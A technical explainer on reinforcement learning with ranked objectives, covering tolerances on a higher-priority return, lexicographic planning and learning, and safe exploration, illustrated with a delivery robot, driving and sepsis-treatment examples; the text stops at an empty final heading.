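# Reinforcement learning that explores while keeping a higher-priority return near its optimum

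## Two objectives, one priority and a tolerance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard setting, the reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. But many practical tasks have several aims, often of different rank. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car changing lanes, where avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane, which ranks above regulating speed. A car that saved a few seconds by accepting more collisions would fail at the task, whatever its total reward.

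In one family of methods for such cases, the agent estimates the best result it could achieve on the higher-ranked objective. It then pursues the lower-ranked objective only through behavior that keeps the higher-ranked result within a set distance of that best, called the tolerance or slack. The same rule can govern exploration. If the agent tries only new options that are within tolerance, it should be able to learn without doing much damage to the higher-ranked objective.

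### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. *A Practical Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a frozen lake, a grid of sixteen squares that the agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. Four of the squares are holes. The squares are the states, and the four directions of movement are the actions. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

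A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each of several actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. When the ice is slippery, a move toward the goal from the square beside it succeeds with probability 0.8, so its Q-value is 0.8 plus the discounted return the agent can still expect from the squares it may slide to instead. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does there on average.

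The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the Q-values and has to estimate them from experience. Exploration means trying actions whose consequences are still uncertain, including some that currently look worse than others. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one.

### When trial and error is costly

In a simulator, exploration takes little more than computing time, and an agent that falls through the simulated ice starts again in its corner. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls this "simulator omnipotence", meaning that researchers own the process that generates the data and can produce millions of trial runs at negligible cost.

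Physical machines often cannot recover from a mistake and start again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the guarantees of standard exploration algorithms depend on ergodicity, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A robot helicopter violates this assumption by crashing, and Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before they had explored a reasonable amount. Exploration can also endanger people. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that hits cars and pedestrians while it explores traffic. They add that the problem disappears where a high-fidelity simulator or a massive stored dataset exists, because the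 agent can then make its mistakes offline. Perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving, however.

The agent also cannot sort its actions into routine ones and experiments. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that while the dynamics are uncertain, the consequences of any action are too, so every interaction is in that sense exploratory.

Maximizing expected return does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses, as *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out in arguing for a different criterion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 lowers the expected return by 0.1, the same as a certain loss of 0.1. A tolerance on expected return has the same weakness because it limits only average harm. A designer who cares about the worst case has to build that concern into the reward or add another safeguard.

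### The near-optimal policy set

Let J1(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reward that the agent must protect. This is the higher-priority return. Let J2(π) be its expected return on the lower-priority objective, and let J1* be the largest J1 that any policy achieves. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the near-optimal policy set is

{π : J1* − J1(π) ≤ ε}

and the task is to find the policy in this set with the highest J2. At ε = 0 the lower-priority objective serves only to break exact ties. That is a lexicographic order, so named because dictionaries work the same way: the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. A positive ε widens what counts as a tie. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the definition to any number of objectives by repeating the step. Each objective in turn narrows the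 set of policies that the objectives above it have left, and the tolerance at each step applies to the best result still achievable within that set.

If the tolerance is measured from the optimum, the designer need not know beforehand how much safety the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that put a fixed limit on expected cost, such as constrained Markov decision processes. A fixed limit may be unattainable, leaving no acceptable policy, whereas the near-optimal set contains at least the best policy. The drawback is that a near-optimal policy may still be bad. If every route through a building is dangerous, a policy within ε of the safest route is dangerous too.

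The set ranges over whole policies, and both Qiu and colleagues and Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, regard computing it directly as impractical. Rietz and colleagues instead impose a condition that the agent can check one state at a time. Write Q1 for the Q-value under the protected reward. An action a is acceptable in state s if

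max over a′ of Q1(s, a′) − Q1(s, a) ≤ ε

The actions that pass form the permitted action set. Rietz and colleagues call it the "action indifference space" because all of these actions are acceptable for the higher-priority objective. If Q1 is the value of taking an action and then following the best policy for the protected reward, the left-hand side is the negative of the action's advantage.

Both conditions use the symbol ε, but a return-level tolerance caps the shortfall of a whole policy, wherever the loss arises, while a per-state tolerance caps the shortfall of each choice. Small losses in many states add up, so an agent that stays within the per-state tolerance everywhere can still end up more than ε below J1*.

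Neither definition requires J1 to measure safety. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) distinguishes two uses of "safe": avoiding states and actions that could cause catastrophic failure, and performing at least as well as a known baseline policy. In the baseline sense, the learner protects its performance on the task itself and explores only as far as that requirement allows.

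### A robot with three actions

Suppose a delivery robot meets a group of people in a corridor. It can wait for them to pass, take another corridor, or cut through the group. Q1 measures safety and Q2 measures progress with the delivery.

| Action | Q1 (safety) | Q2 (delivery) | Shortfall in Q1 | Q1 + Q2 | ½·Q1 + Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go around | −0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
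| Cut through | −6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

With a per-state tolerance of 0.5, the robot may wait or go around, but it may not cut through. It goes around because that has the higher Q2 of the two permitted actions. In this state it would do the same with any tolerance from 0.4 to just under 6. Below 0.4 it would wait, and it would cut through only at 6 or above.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the same procedure as an algorithm for any ordered list of Q-functions. The algorithm starts with all available actions. For each Q-function in turn, it discards the actions whose values are more than the margin below that of the best remaining action, with no margin for the last Q-function. The margin also allows for error in the learned Q-values. Two equally good actions may have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998 because learning has not finished, and a strict ordering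 would discard one of them before the lower-priority objective was considered.

In the corridor example, a return-level tolerance of 0.5 would let the robot cut through occasionally. Suppose this is the only choice in which the robot can lose any safety. A policy that cuts through once in 56 times and otherwise goes around has an expected Q1 of exactly −0.5, which is within tolerance, and a slightly higher expected Q2 than always going around. The per-state rule forbids this policy because each action has to be within tolerance by itself.

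### Why a weighted sum does not express priority

Adding the two objectives, perhaps with a large weight on safety, and running an ordinary algorithm on the total would be simpler, but the selected action would depend on how the two rewards are scaled. In the table, the plain sum also selects "go around", but the robot cuts through if the weight on Q1 falls below about 0.89 and waits if it rises above 7.5. Rietz and colleagues make the general point that a low-priority objective with a large enough reward scale can still override a high-priority one. A tolerance also depends on scale, since 0.5 means something only in the units of the safety reward, but rescaling the delivery reward leaves the permitted set unchanged.

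Tuning the weight does not always help. If the shortcut is worth 90 instead of 9, going around beats cutting through only when the weight on Q1 exceeds about 15.4, and beats waiting only when the weight is below 7.5, so no weight selects going around. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes the general limitation that this example illustrates: linear weighting cannot find solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another.

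*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the values achievable by stationary policies form a convex set, so each Pareto-optimal point can be recovered with some choice of linear weights. This is compatible with the previous result because policies may randomize. A robot that waits fourteen times out of fifteen and cuts through once has the same expected Q1 as one that always goes around, −0.4, and a higher expected Q2, about 6.9 against 4. Judged by averages, going around is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, but someone may still object to the robot driving through a crowd once in fifteen trips. The designer also still has to find suitable weights. Qiu and colleagues observe that practitioners end up setting extreme weights by hand and searching, with no guarantee that the higher-priority objectives are met.

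Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, settle a stricter version of the question, whether a single reward function can rank all policies as a lexicographic order does. They prove that if any single reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking, a fixed linear weighting of the original rewards can too. Outside degenerate cases, no single reward can therefore reproduce a lexicographic order, because any weight on J2 lets a gain in J2 outweigh a sufficiently small gain in J1, while zero weight leaves ties in J1 unbroken. Their result also covers maximizing J2 while keeping J1 above a threshold, which is the near-optimal set problem when the threshold is J1* − ε.

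The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any one stationary, deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal. They still prefer to require that the reward rank every policy correctly, including imperfect ones, because learning in complex environments seldom reaches the optimum. Rietz and colleagues build a single reward for the lexicographic problem by assigning minus infinity to forbidden actions, which no finite weighting of the original rewards can reproduce.

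Even a reward designed to prioritize some criteria over others can fail to do so. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a system to generate scientific ideas against a checklist of nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary (including grounding and feasibility) and four secondary. The reward counts only the primary criteria once an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore earns 7, more than the 5 earned by an idea that meets all five primary criteria.

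### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A method may guarantee that its final policy respects the priority, or that every policy it runs during learning does too. Yang and colleagues use the term "safe exploration" only for the stronger guarantee, that all intermediate policies are safe. The problem statement in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) treats task performance and safety differently. The learner tries to keep regret, the accumulated gap in task performance to the best policy, small during learning, but it must keep the expected safety cost within its limit in every episode.

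Lexicographic methods do not automatically meet that standard. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms converge to a safe policy but do not guarantee safety during learning. This is because the convergence proof for their value-based algorithms requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. For the proof to guarantee that the delivery robot learns to avoid crowds, the robot would have to keep cutting through them, though less and less often. Rietz and colleagues claim that their method respects priorities during learning, but it first learns the top-ranked objective without restrictions, so the protection starts only once an estimate of Q1 exists.

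That dependence is hard to avoid because the permitted action set is defined through Q1, Q1 depends on how the environment behaves, and the agent learns how the environment behaves by acting in it. *DOPE* (2021) describes the same circular dependence for policies that must satisfy a cost limit. The set of safe policies depends on unknown transition probabilities, so the learner cannot know the set when it begins. *DOPE* therefore assumes that the learner is given one safe policy in advance.

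## Planning with slack: lexicographic Markov decision processes

An agent that starts with a correct model of its environment (the transition probabilities and rewards) does not have to try actions to learn which ones are safe. It can compute its Q-values from the model, so choosing a policy becomes a planning problem. Planning researchers used this easier setting to work out how a tolerance on single actions relates to a tolerance on the whole return.

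### Ordered criteria with a threshold

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate ranked objectives with Leibniz's ass, a hungry animal that stands midway between two plates of food. Nobody steals from either plate while it stays there, but if it walks to one plate and eats, someone may empty the other. If the ass ranks guarding the plates above eating, it stays in the middle and starves.

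Their solution ranks eating first but stops counting food beyond the amount the ass needs to stay alive. All policies that provide enough food then tie on the first criterion and are compared by the number of stolen plates. The cap matters because a second criterion has no effect unless the first has several optimal solutions. The algorithm narrows the choice of actions one criterion at a time, keeping only the actions that tie exactly for best.

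The designer has to choose the cap in advance, as with a fixed limit on cost. But if no policy can reach the cap, the ordering still selects the policy that provides the most food.

Gábor and colleagues also tested the idea on tic-tac-toe, with the result of the game as the first criterion and a quick finish as the second. Depending on the opponent, the two-criteria learner avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the endings it could reach, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner that considered only the result. Neither learner had a rule for trying new moves, but the second criterion led to exploration as a side effect. The two-criteria learner initially assumed that an untried move would take no time, so it favored untried moves among those that seemed equally good on the first criterion. When Gábor and colleagues gave the single-criterion learner a standard exploration rule, it did about as well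 as the two-criteria learner.

### Slack measured from the optimum

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, replace the cap with slack. Their example is a car that can drive itself on main roads and highways but needs a human driver elsewhere. The driver wants to arrive quickly and to avoid driving while tired. Wray and colleagues consider a strict ranking too rigid for such problems because it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost.

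Their model, the lexicographic Markov decision process (LMDP), is an MDP with several ranked reward functions. Each objective has a slack δ, the amount of its expected return that the agent may give up to improve lower-ranked objectives. The ranking can also differ between states. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with some slack to allow for roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first, with no slack.

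Lexicographic value iteration solves the LMDP by adapting value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly recalculates each state's value as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. The lexicographic version first runs this procedure for the top objective with all actions available. It then restricts each state to its permitted action set, using a per-state tolerance η, and runs value iteration for the second objective with only those actions. It keeps shrinking the set in the same way for any further objectives. The designer specifies δ, the acceptable total loss, and the planner has to derive η from it.

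### From a loss per action to a loss in total

Wray and colleagues prove that η = (1 − γ)δ is small enough. To see why, let V1*(s) be the best value that any policy achieves from state s on the top objective, and let V1^π(s) be the value of the policy π that the planner finally selects. The shortfall of π's action in s is

d(s) = V1*(s) − Q1(s, π(s))

Here Q1(s, π(s)) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V1* of the next state s′. Similarly, V1^π(s) is the same immediate reward plus γ times the expected V1^π of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and gives

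V1*(s) − V1^π(s) = d(s) + γ · E[V1*(s′) − V1^π(s′)]

The last term is the same gap one step later, so the equation can be applied to it again, and then again to the gap after that. Starting from state s₀, this gives

V1*(s₀) − V1^π(s₀) = E[d(s₀) + γ·d(s₁) + γ²·d(s₂) + …]

The total loss is therefore the discounted sum of the losses from individual actions. If no action loses more than η, the sum is at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals η/(1 − γ). Setting η = (1 − γ)δ makes this bound δ.

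Suppose the delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.95. The per-state tolerance of 0.5 that let it go around the group of people then allows a total loss of up to 0.5/0.05 = 10, which occurs if the robot loses the full 0.5 at every step. To guarantee a total loss of at most 0.5, the robot needs η = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. But going around has a shortfall of 0.4, so the robot would have to wait for every group it met, even if it met only one.

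A return-level tolerance of 0.5 would allow that single detour, which lowers the return by 0.4. It would even allow a detour now and another every 32 steps, since the discounted sum of those losses is just under 0.5. The per-state rule excludes these detours because it limits each loss to an amount that could be repeated at every later step without exceeding the tolerance. Setting η = (1 − γ)δ therefore always keeps the policy within the return-level tolerance, but it also excludes many other policies that meet it. The rule gets stricter as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.5 allows a loss of only 0.005 per action.

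Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that a designer can relax in practice. Relaxing it allows more useful actions but loses the guarantee. A designer can instead constrain the policy's total return directly, which turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies the same layered procedure to tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Its first objective is the largest single cost along the route instead of the sum, which suits a designer who worries more about one serious failure than about many small ones. The planner still minimizes an expected value, so it can choose a route with a small chance of disaster if the average is low enough. By the same argument as above, a slack of ε per action can lose up to hε in total over h steps.

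### Driving through ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested lexicographic value iteration on road maps of parts of ten American cities. A state consists of the previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner chooses a road and, where the road allows it, whether to turn on autonomous driving. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 per transition. The time cost is the number of seconds on the road plus five for each intersection, and the fatigue cost is significant only when a tired driver drives manually. The slack was ten seconds of expected travel time.

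On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the resulting policy takes a direct route when the driver is attentive and a longer one with more autonomous driving when the driver is tired. This is the intended behavior, but the example illustrates the method more than it tests safety, because avoiding manual driving is a proxy for avoiding accidents.

The evidence on computing time is firmer. In the experiments, lexicographic value iteration took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum. On the largest problem, New York, which has 3,608 states, it took about four and a half hours on a standard processor, compared with four for the weighted sum. A version for graphics processors finished in under nine minutes. Respecting a ranking therefore adds a modest amount of computing time when a model is available and the states are few enough to list.

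Rankings that change between states are harder to justify. The convergence proof assumes that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed, as might happen if that group contains the goal. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that the LMDP offers no principled way to group the states and no way to resolve conflicts between the groups' policies. For example, the policy for one part of a warehouse might send a robot through a doorway, while the policy for the other side sends it back.

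In simulation, Rustagi and colleagues tested an LMDP adapted to several rankings. Its policies reached the goal in 28% of trials in a warehouse, 39% in an underwater sampling task and 89% in a taxi task. Their own method computes a separate policy for each context, such as a zone with slippery floors, combines the policies, and checks whether the goal is reachable from every state. If not, it recomputes policies starting from the lowest-ranked context involved, leaving those for higher-ranked contexts unchanged. This method reached the goal in every trial when the researchers specified each state's context. When it inferred the contexts from ten demonstrations, it reached the goal in 96% of warehouse trials, 97% of underwater trials and 63% of taxi trials.

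### Leaving the second objective to a person

A planner can leave the final choice to its user. Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, propose that a decision support system return a set of near-optimal actions instead of a single best one. In medicine, the physician could then choose between treatments based on side effects, expense or the patient's preferences, without the model needing to include these factors.

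In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) develop a model-free way to learn such sets. They cannot predict what a clinician will choose, so they evaluate a set of treatments by assuming the clinician always picks the worst option available. They also show that keeping every action whose optimal Q-value is within the margin does not keep the whole policy within the margin, because the optimal Q-value assumes optimal choices from then on. If the clinician again picks a suboptimal action at the next decision, the losses accumulate, as they did for the robot.

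Their algorithm instead evaluates each action assuming that later choices will be the worst permitted ones. It keeps the action if its value is still at least (1 − ζ) times the optimal value of the state, where ζ is the permitted fraction of loss. In a process that never returns to an earlier state and has no negative rewards, exactly one choice of permitted actions for each state satisfies this rule, and the algorithm finds it. Where states can recur, there may be no solution. Permitting an action in one state can lower the value of an action in another state below its threshold, and the sets of permitted actions may keep changing. On a frozen lake with 64 squares, the simple threshold on optimal Q-values violated the margin for every ζ between 0 and 0.04, while the new algorithm stayed within it. The simple threshold offered only slightly more actions.

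Tang and colleagues use a proportional margin because a fixed loss in value can matter much more to a very sick patient than to a healthier one. They applied the method to records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the reward depended only on survival. With a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, often with similar doses. The resulting policy's value was about 8% below that of the estimated optimal policy by one statistical estimate, which exceeds the intended margin, and about 3% below by another. Both estimates were calculated from the existing records, without treating patients with the policy.

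A clinician should still review the options, because the algorithm sometimes treated the highest doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that either choice led to similar outcomes. They also found a larger number of acceptable treatments for healthier patients, and suspect that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The proportional margin may also contribute, since 5% allows a larger loss when the value is high.

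### Ranking the task above its side effects

In sepsis treatment, the patient's survival has top priority. The mathematics of slack is the same whichever objective comes first, and in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) put the agent's task first and the avoidance of harm second. They use "negative side effect" to mean a harmful consequence that the agent's model leaves out. Their journal article, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room quickly. Its designers modeled the time this takes but overlooked the rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

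The agent first gathers information about side effects, from people or by exploring. It uses this data to train a model that predicts a penalty for each action in each state. It then plans again, with the task as the first objective and minimizing the penalty as the second. The slack is the amount of task performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects.

Saisubramanian and colleagues have practical reasons for this order. Designers have usually tested the model of the task carefully, so it is worth building on. Users may also accept a little dirt rather than wait ten times as long for the robot to finish. The method is meant only for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

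Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the slack the agent needs. The planner solves the task once with all actions and once without the actions that cause side effects, and the slack is the difference in expected return between the two solutions. If no solution exists without those actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to set the slack. In simulated box-pushing and driving, the calculated slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. As they raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount, the penalty for side effects tended to fall, with little change in the cost of the task.

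This calculation gives a tolerance on the return, which can become useless when converted to a per-state tolerance. In the driving task, the car splashes water if it crosses a puddle at high speed. Each move has a penalty of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. If the best route crosses five puddles and has no good alternative, slowing down for all of them adds at most 5 to the total penalty, so a slack of δ = 5 is enough. But with γ = 0.95, the rule η = (1 − γ)δ allows a loss of only 0.25 per action. Slowing down for a single puddle loses 1, so a planner that applied the rule strictly would cross all five at high speed.

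A more basic problem is that when the task ranks first, the slack limits the loss to the task but not the harm. Suppose the delivery robot ranks delivery above safety. Cutting through the group is worth 9 for the delivery, going around 4, and waiting 1. With any slack below 5, cutting through is the only permitted action, and it would remain so if its safety value were −6,000 instead of −6. With a slack of 5 or more, the robot stops driving through people, but only because the delivery value lost by going around is now within the slack. This is acceptable when the harm is dirt on a rug, but when people could be injured, safety has to rank first, or the planner has to exclude the dangerous actions before it compares the rest.

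Exploration raises the same difficulty, because an agent that learns about side effects by trying actions has to cause some of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested agents that took a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and all three learned to reduce side effects within a reasonable number of trials. These agents explored in a simulator, which the article also recommends for risky settings such as autonomous driving. An agent can instead learn from people, for example from a person who watches it and stops it after a mistake. Learning from these corrections required relatively few examples, but the person has to watch constantly.

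*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to harm that arises from several agents acting together, again keeping each task within a given slack of its optimum.

### A planner that prefers to stand still

An agent that puts safety first may do nothing if doing nothing is perfectly safe. This problem does not arise in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), where the planner looks for a trajectory that reaches the goal, so standing still is not an option. The planner ranks distance from obstacles first and path length second, and finds short paths among those with the greatest clearance.

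Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, study a case where it is. Their planner, TierCEM, builds on the cross-entropy method. To find a good plan, this method repeatedly draws many action sequences from a probability distribution, selects the best ones, and shifts the distribution toward them.

TierCEM changes how the planner selects the best sequences. It has a ranked list of constraints, each with a margin that is positive when a plan satisfies the constraint. Starting from the top of the list, it discards the plans that violate each constraint. If a constraint would eliminate all the remaining plans, TierCEM selects the ones that violate it least. If some plans satisfy every constraint, it selects those with the largest margin on the last one. TierCEM doesn't use slack around an optimum. Once a plan satisfies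 a constraint above the last one, a larger margin on that constraint doesn't affect the selection, as with the cap on food in Gábor and colleagues' example.

The navigation test has a lane from start to goal with a forbidden disk in the way, so the agent must either leave the lane or cross the disk. Task progress ranked first, and the two spatial constraints followed in either order. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran 20 episodes with each order. The planner ran ten rounds, and in each it sampled 1,200 sequences of eight actions and kept the best 24. It then carried out four actions and planned again.

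| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the higher-ranked spatial constraint | Violated the lower-ranked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 40 of 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Weighted sum, weights 25 to 1 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Constrained cross-entropy, an earlier method, satisfies all constraints before it considers the task, and in this test it did so by not moving. The weighted sum did as well as TierCEM when its weights were in a ratio of 25 to 1, but at 2.5 to 1 it violated the higher-ranked constraint in 16 of 40 episodes. TierCEM's advantage in this test is that the designer only has to rank the constraints, without searching for weights that produce the desired ranking.

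When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress last, TierCEM stalled as well. In ten runs on each of four versions of the course, it violated neither spatial constraint but never reached the goal. Ranking progress first fixed this, and the obstacle still mattered because TierCEM used the spatial constraints to choose among the plans that made progress. In their later experiments, a plan passes the progress test if it brings an object any closer to its goal. This requirement is much weaker than near-optimal progress, so it leaves more room for the lower-ranked constraints. A designer who wants to avoid stalling can therefore require a minimum of progress without putting the whole task ahead of safety.

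However, the order does not always produce a sensible compromise. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, TierCEM spent 65% of its steps outside the lane when the lane ranked last. Constrained cross-entropy placed the block about as accurately while almost never leaving the lane, so TierCEM violated a constraint it could have satisfied. TierCEM did better when the goal was farther away, leaving the block an average of 31 pixels from the goal at the greatest distance tested, compared with 88 for constrained cross-entropy.

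The agent also cannot always stand still. In another test, it had momentum and started 1.6 units from the disk. At a speed of 1.4, it could stop within 0.82 units and avoid the disk. At a speed of 2, it needed 1.67 units to stop, so it hit the disk even though avoiding it was the top priority. Every available plan violated the first constraint, and TierCEM could only choose the one with the smallest violation.

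These results also depend on the accuracy of the model. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested two kinds of error on a similar course with a safe route to the goal. When the planner received noisy measurements of the distance to each boundary, it became too cautious and stopped short of the goal. When the measurements were exact but the planner's model had an 80% error in speed, it planned safe routes but then violated the constraints in three of five runs.

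## Learning lexicographic policies from experience

An agent without an accurate model has to estimate its Q-values from the rewards it receives. Skalse and colleagues adapted two kinds of learning algorithm to ranked objectives. One learns Q-values and chooses actions by comparing them, much as lexicographic value iteration does, and the other adjusts the policy directly.

### Q-learning with a permitted action set

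Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way toward r plus the discounted value of the best action in s′. The lexicographic version keeps a separate table for each objective and updates all of them after every step:

Qi(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qi(s, a) + α · (ri + γ · max over a′ in Δi(s′) of Qi(s′, a′))

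Here Δi(s′) contains the actions in s′ that the objectives ranked above i permit. For the top objective it contains every action, so the agent learns Q1 as it would in ordinary Q-learning. Each objective then keeps only the actions whose value is within a tolerance τ of the best remaining action's value. The delivery robot therefore estimates its future progress assuming that it will not drive through groups of people, because Q1 rules that out. The algorithm of Gábor and colleagues is the special case τ = 0.

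Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the strict lexicographic optimum under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factors are below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance τ is positive but smaller than every gap between the Q-values of two actions in the same state.

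The last condition is hard to meet. The delivery robot's two closest safety values, for waiting and going around, differ by 0.4. With any τ below 0.4, the robot waits, as it would under a strict ranking. The theorem therefore covers a tolerance that absorbs estimation errors, but not one that lets the agent give up some safety. The designer also cannot check the condition in advance, because the gaps depend on Q-values that the agent has yet to learn. Read literally, the condition excludes every τ when two actions tie, which is the only case in which a strict ranking uses the second objective. However, the proof seems to require only that τ be smaller than the gaps between unequal values.

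For larger tolerances, the guarantee is weaker. In the limit, the return on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) below its optimum, the same bound as in planning with slack. The return on the second objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) below what the strict lexicographic policy achieves. The third and lower objectives have no such bound, because a larger tolerance may let the agent choose an action that a strict ranking would exclude, and that action can have any value on the third objective. If the robot ranked energy use third, the detour could use any amount of energy.

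A designer could start with a large τ and reduce it during training. Skalse and colleagues expect this to work if τ shrinks slowly. If it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent may keep excluding one of two equally good actions.

### How random exploration breaks the priority

The agent must try everything infinitely often, so it sometimes acts at random. With probability p it picks uniformly from all available actions, and otherwise it applies the ranking. p must approach zero, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite.

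The random step does not depend on the Q-values, including those for safety. Skalse and colleagues used p = 0.05 in their experiments. With three actions to choose from, the delivery robot would then cut through one in 60 groups of people, even after learning how dangerous this is. If it goes around the others, its average shortfall in Q1 is 0.49, which is within a return-level tolerance of 0.5, but each cut through a group violates the per-state tolerance.

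If p instead falls to 1/n at the robot's nth encounter with a group, the robot still cuts through about 2.5 times in the first 1,000 encounters and 4.8 times in the first million.

If the random step instead chose only among permitted actions, the agent might never retry a good action that an early error had excluded. It then couldn't correct the estimate, and the convergence proof would no longer apply. The permitted set is also unreliable at the start of training, when the agent computes it from arbitrary initial values. The guarantee of Skalse and colleagues therefore covers only the final policy.

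### Protecting the return with a multiplier

The second kind of algorithm represents the policy as a function, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters θ. It estimates the gradient of the expected return, the direction in θ that raises the expected return fastest, and takes many small steps in that direction. The agent does not have to compare actions one by one, so these methods also suit continuous actions such as steering angles.

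With two objectives, the algorithm first raises the top objective K1(θ) until it stops improving, at a value k1. It then maximizes K2(θ) subject to K1(θ) ≥ k1 − τ. To handle the constraint, Skalse and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, as do many methods for fixed cost limits, and maximize

K2(θ) + λ · (K1(θ) − k1 + τ)

The multiplier is an automatically adjusted weight on the top objective. It grows while K1 is below k1 − τ and falls toward zero while K1 is above it, so the designer does not have to find the weight by trial and error.

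This tolerance applies to the return, but it is measured from the best return the algorithm has found, which may be below the true optimum. If the agent settles on a mediocre safety policy, the constraint preserves only that mediocre level. Skalse and colleagues let τ shrink to zero during training, so the goal is a strict ranking.

Optimizing the objectives one after another would be slow, so the algorithm optimizes them all at once, with learning rates that shrink faster for lower-ranked objectives. In the long run, the higher-ranked objectives have effectively settled before the lower-ranked ones have much influence, so the result is the same as if the agent had optimized them in order.

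Skalse and colleagues prove that this scheme has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective algorithm it builds on. They use two common algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The A2C version converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. The PPO version converges to within some error of the global optimum, and the error vanishes only as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

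### Tests on three safety tasks

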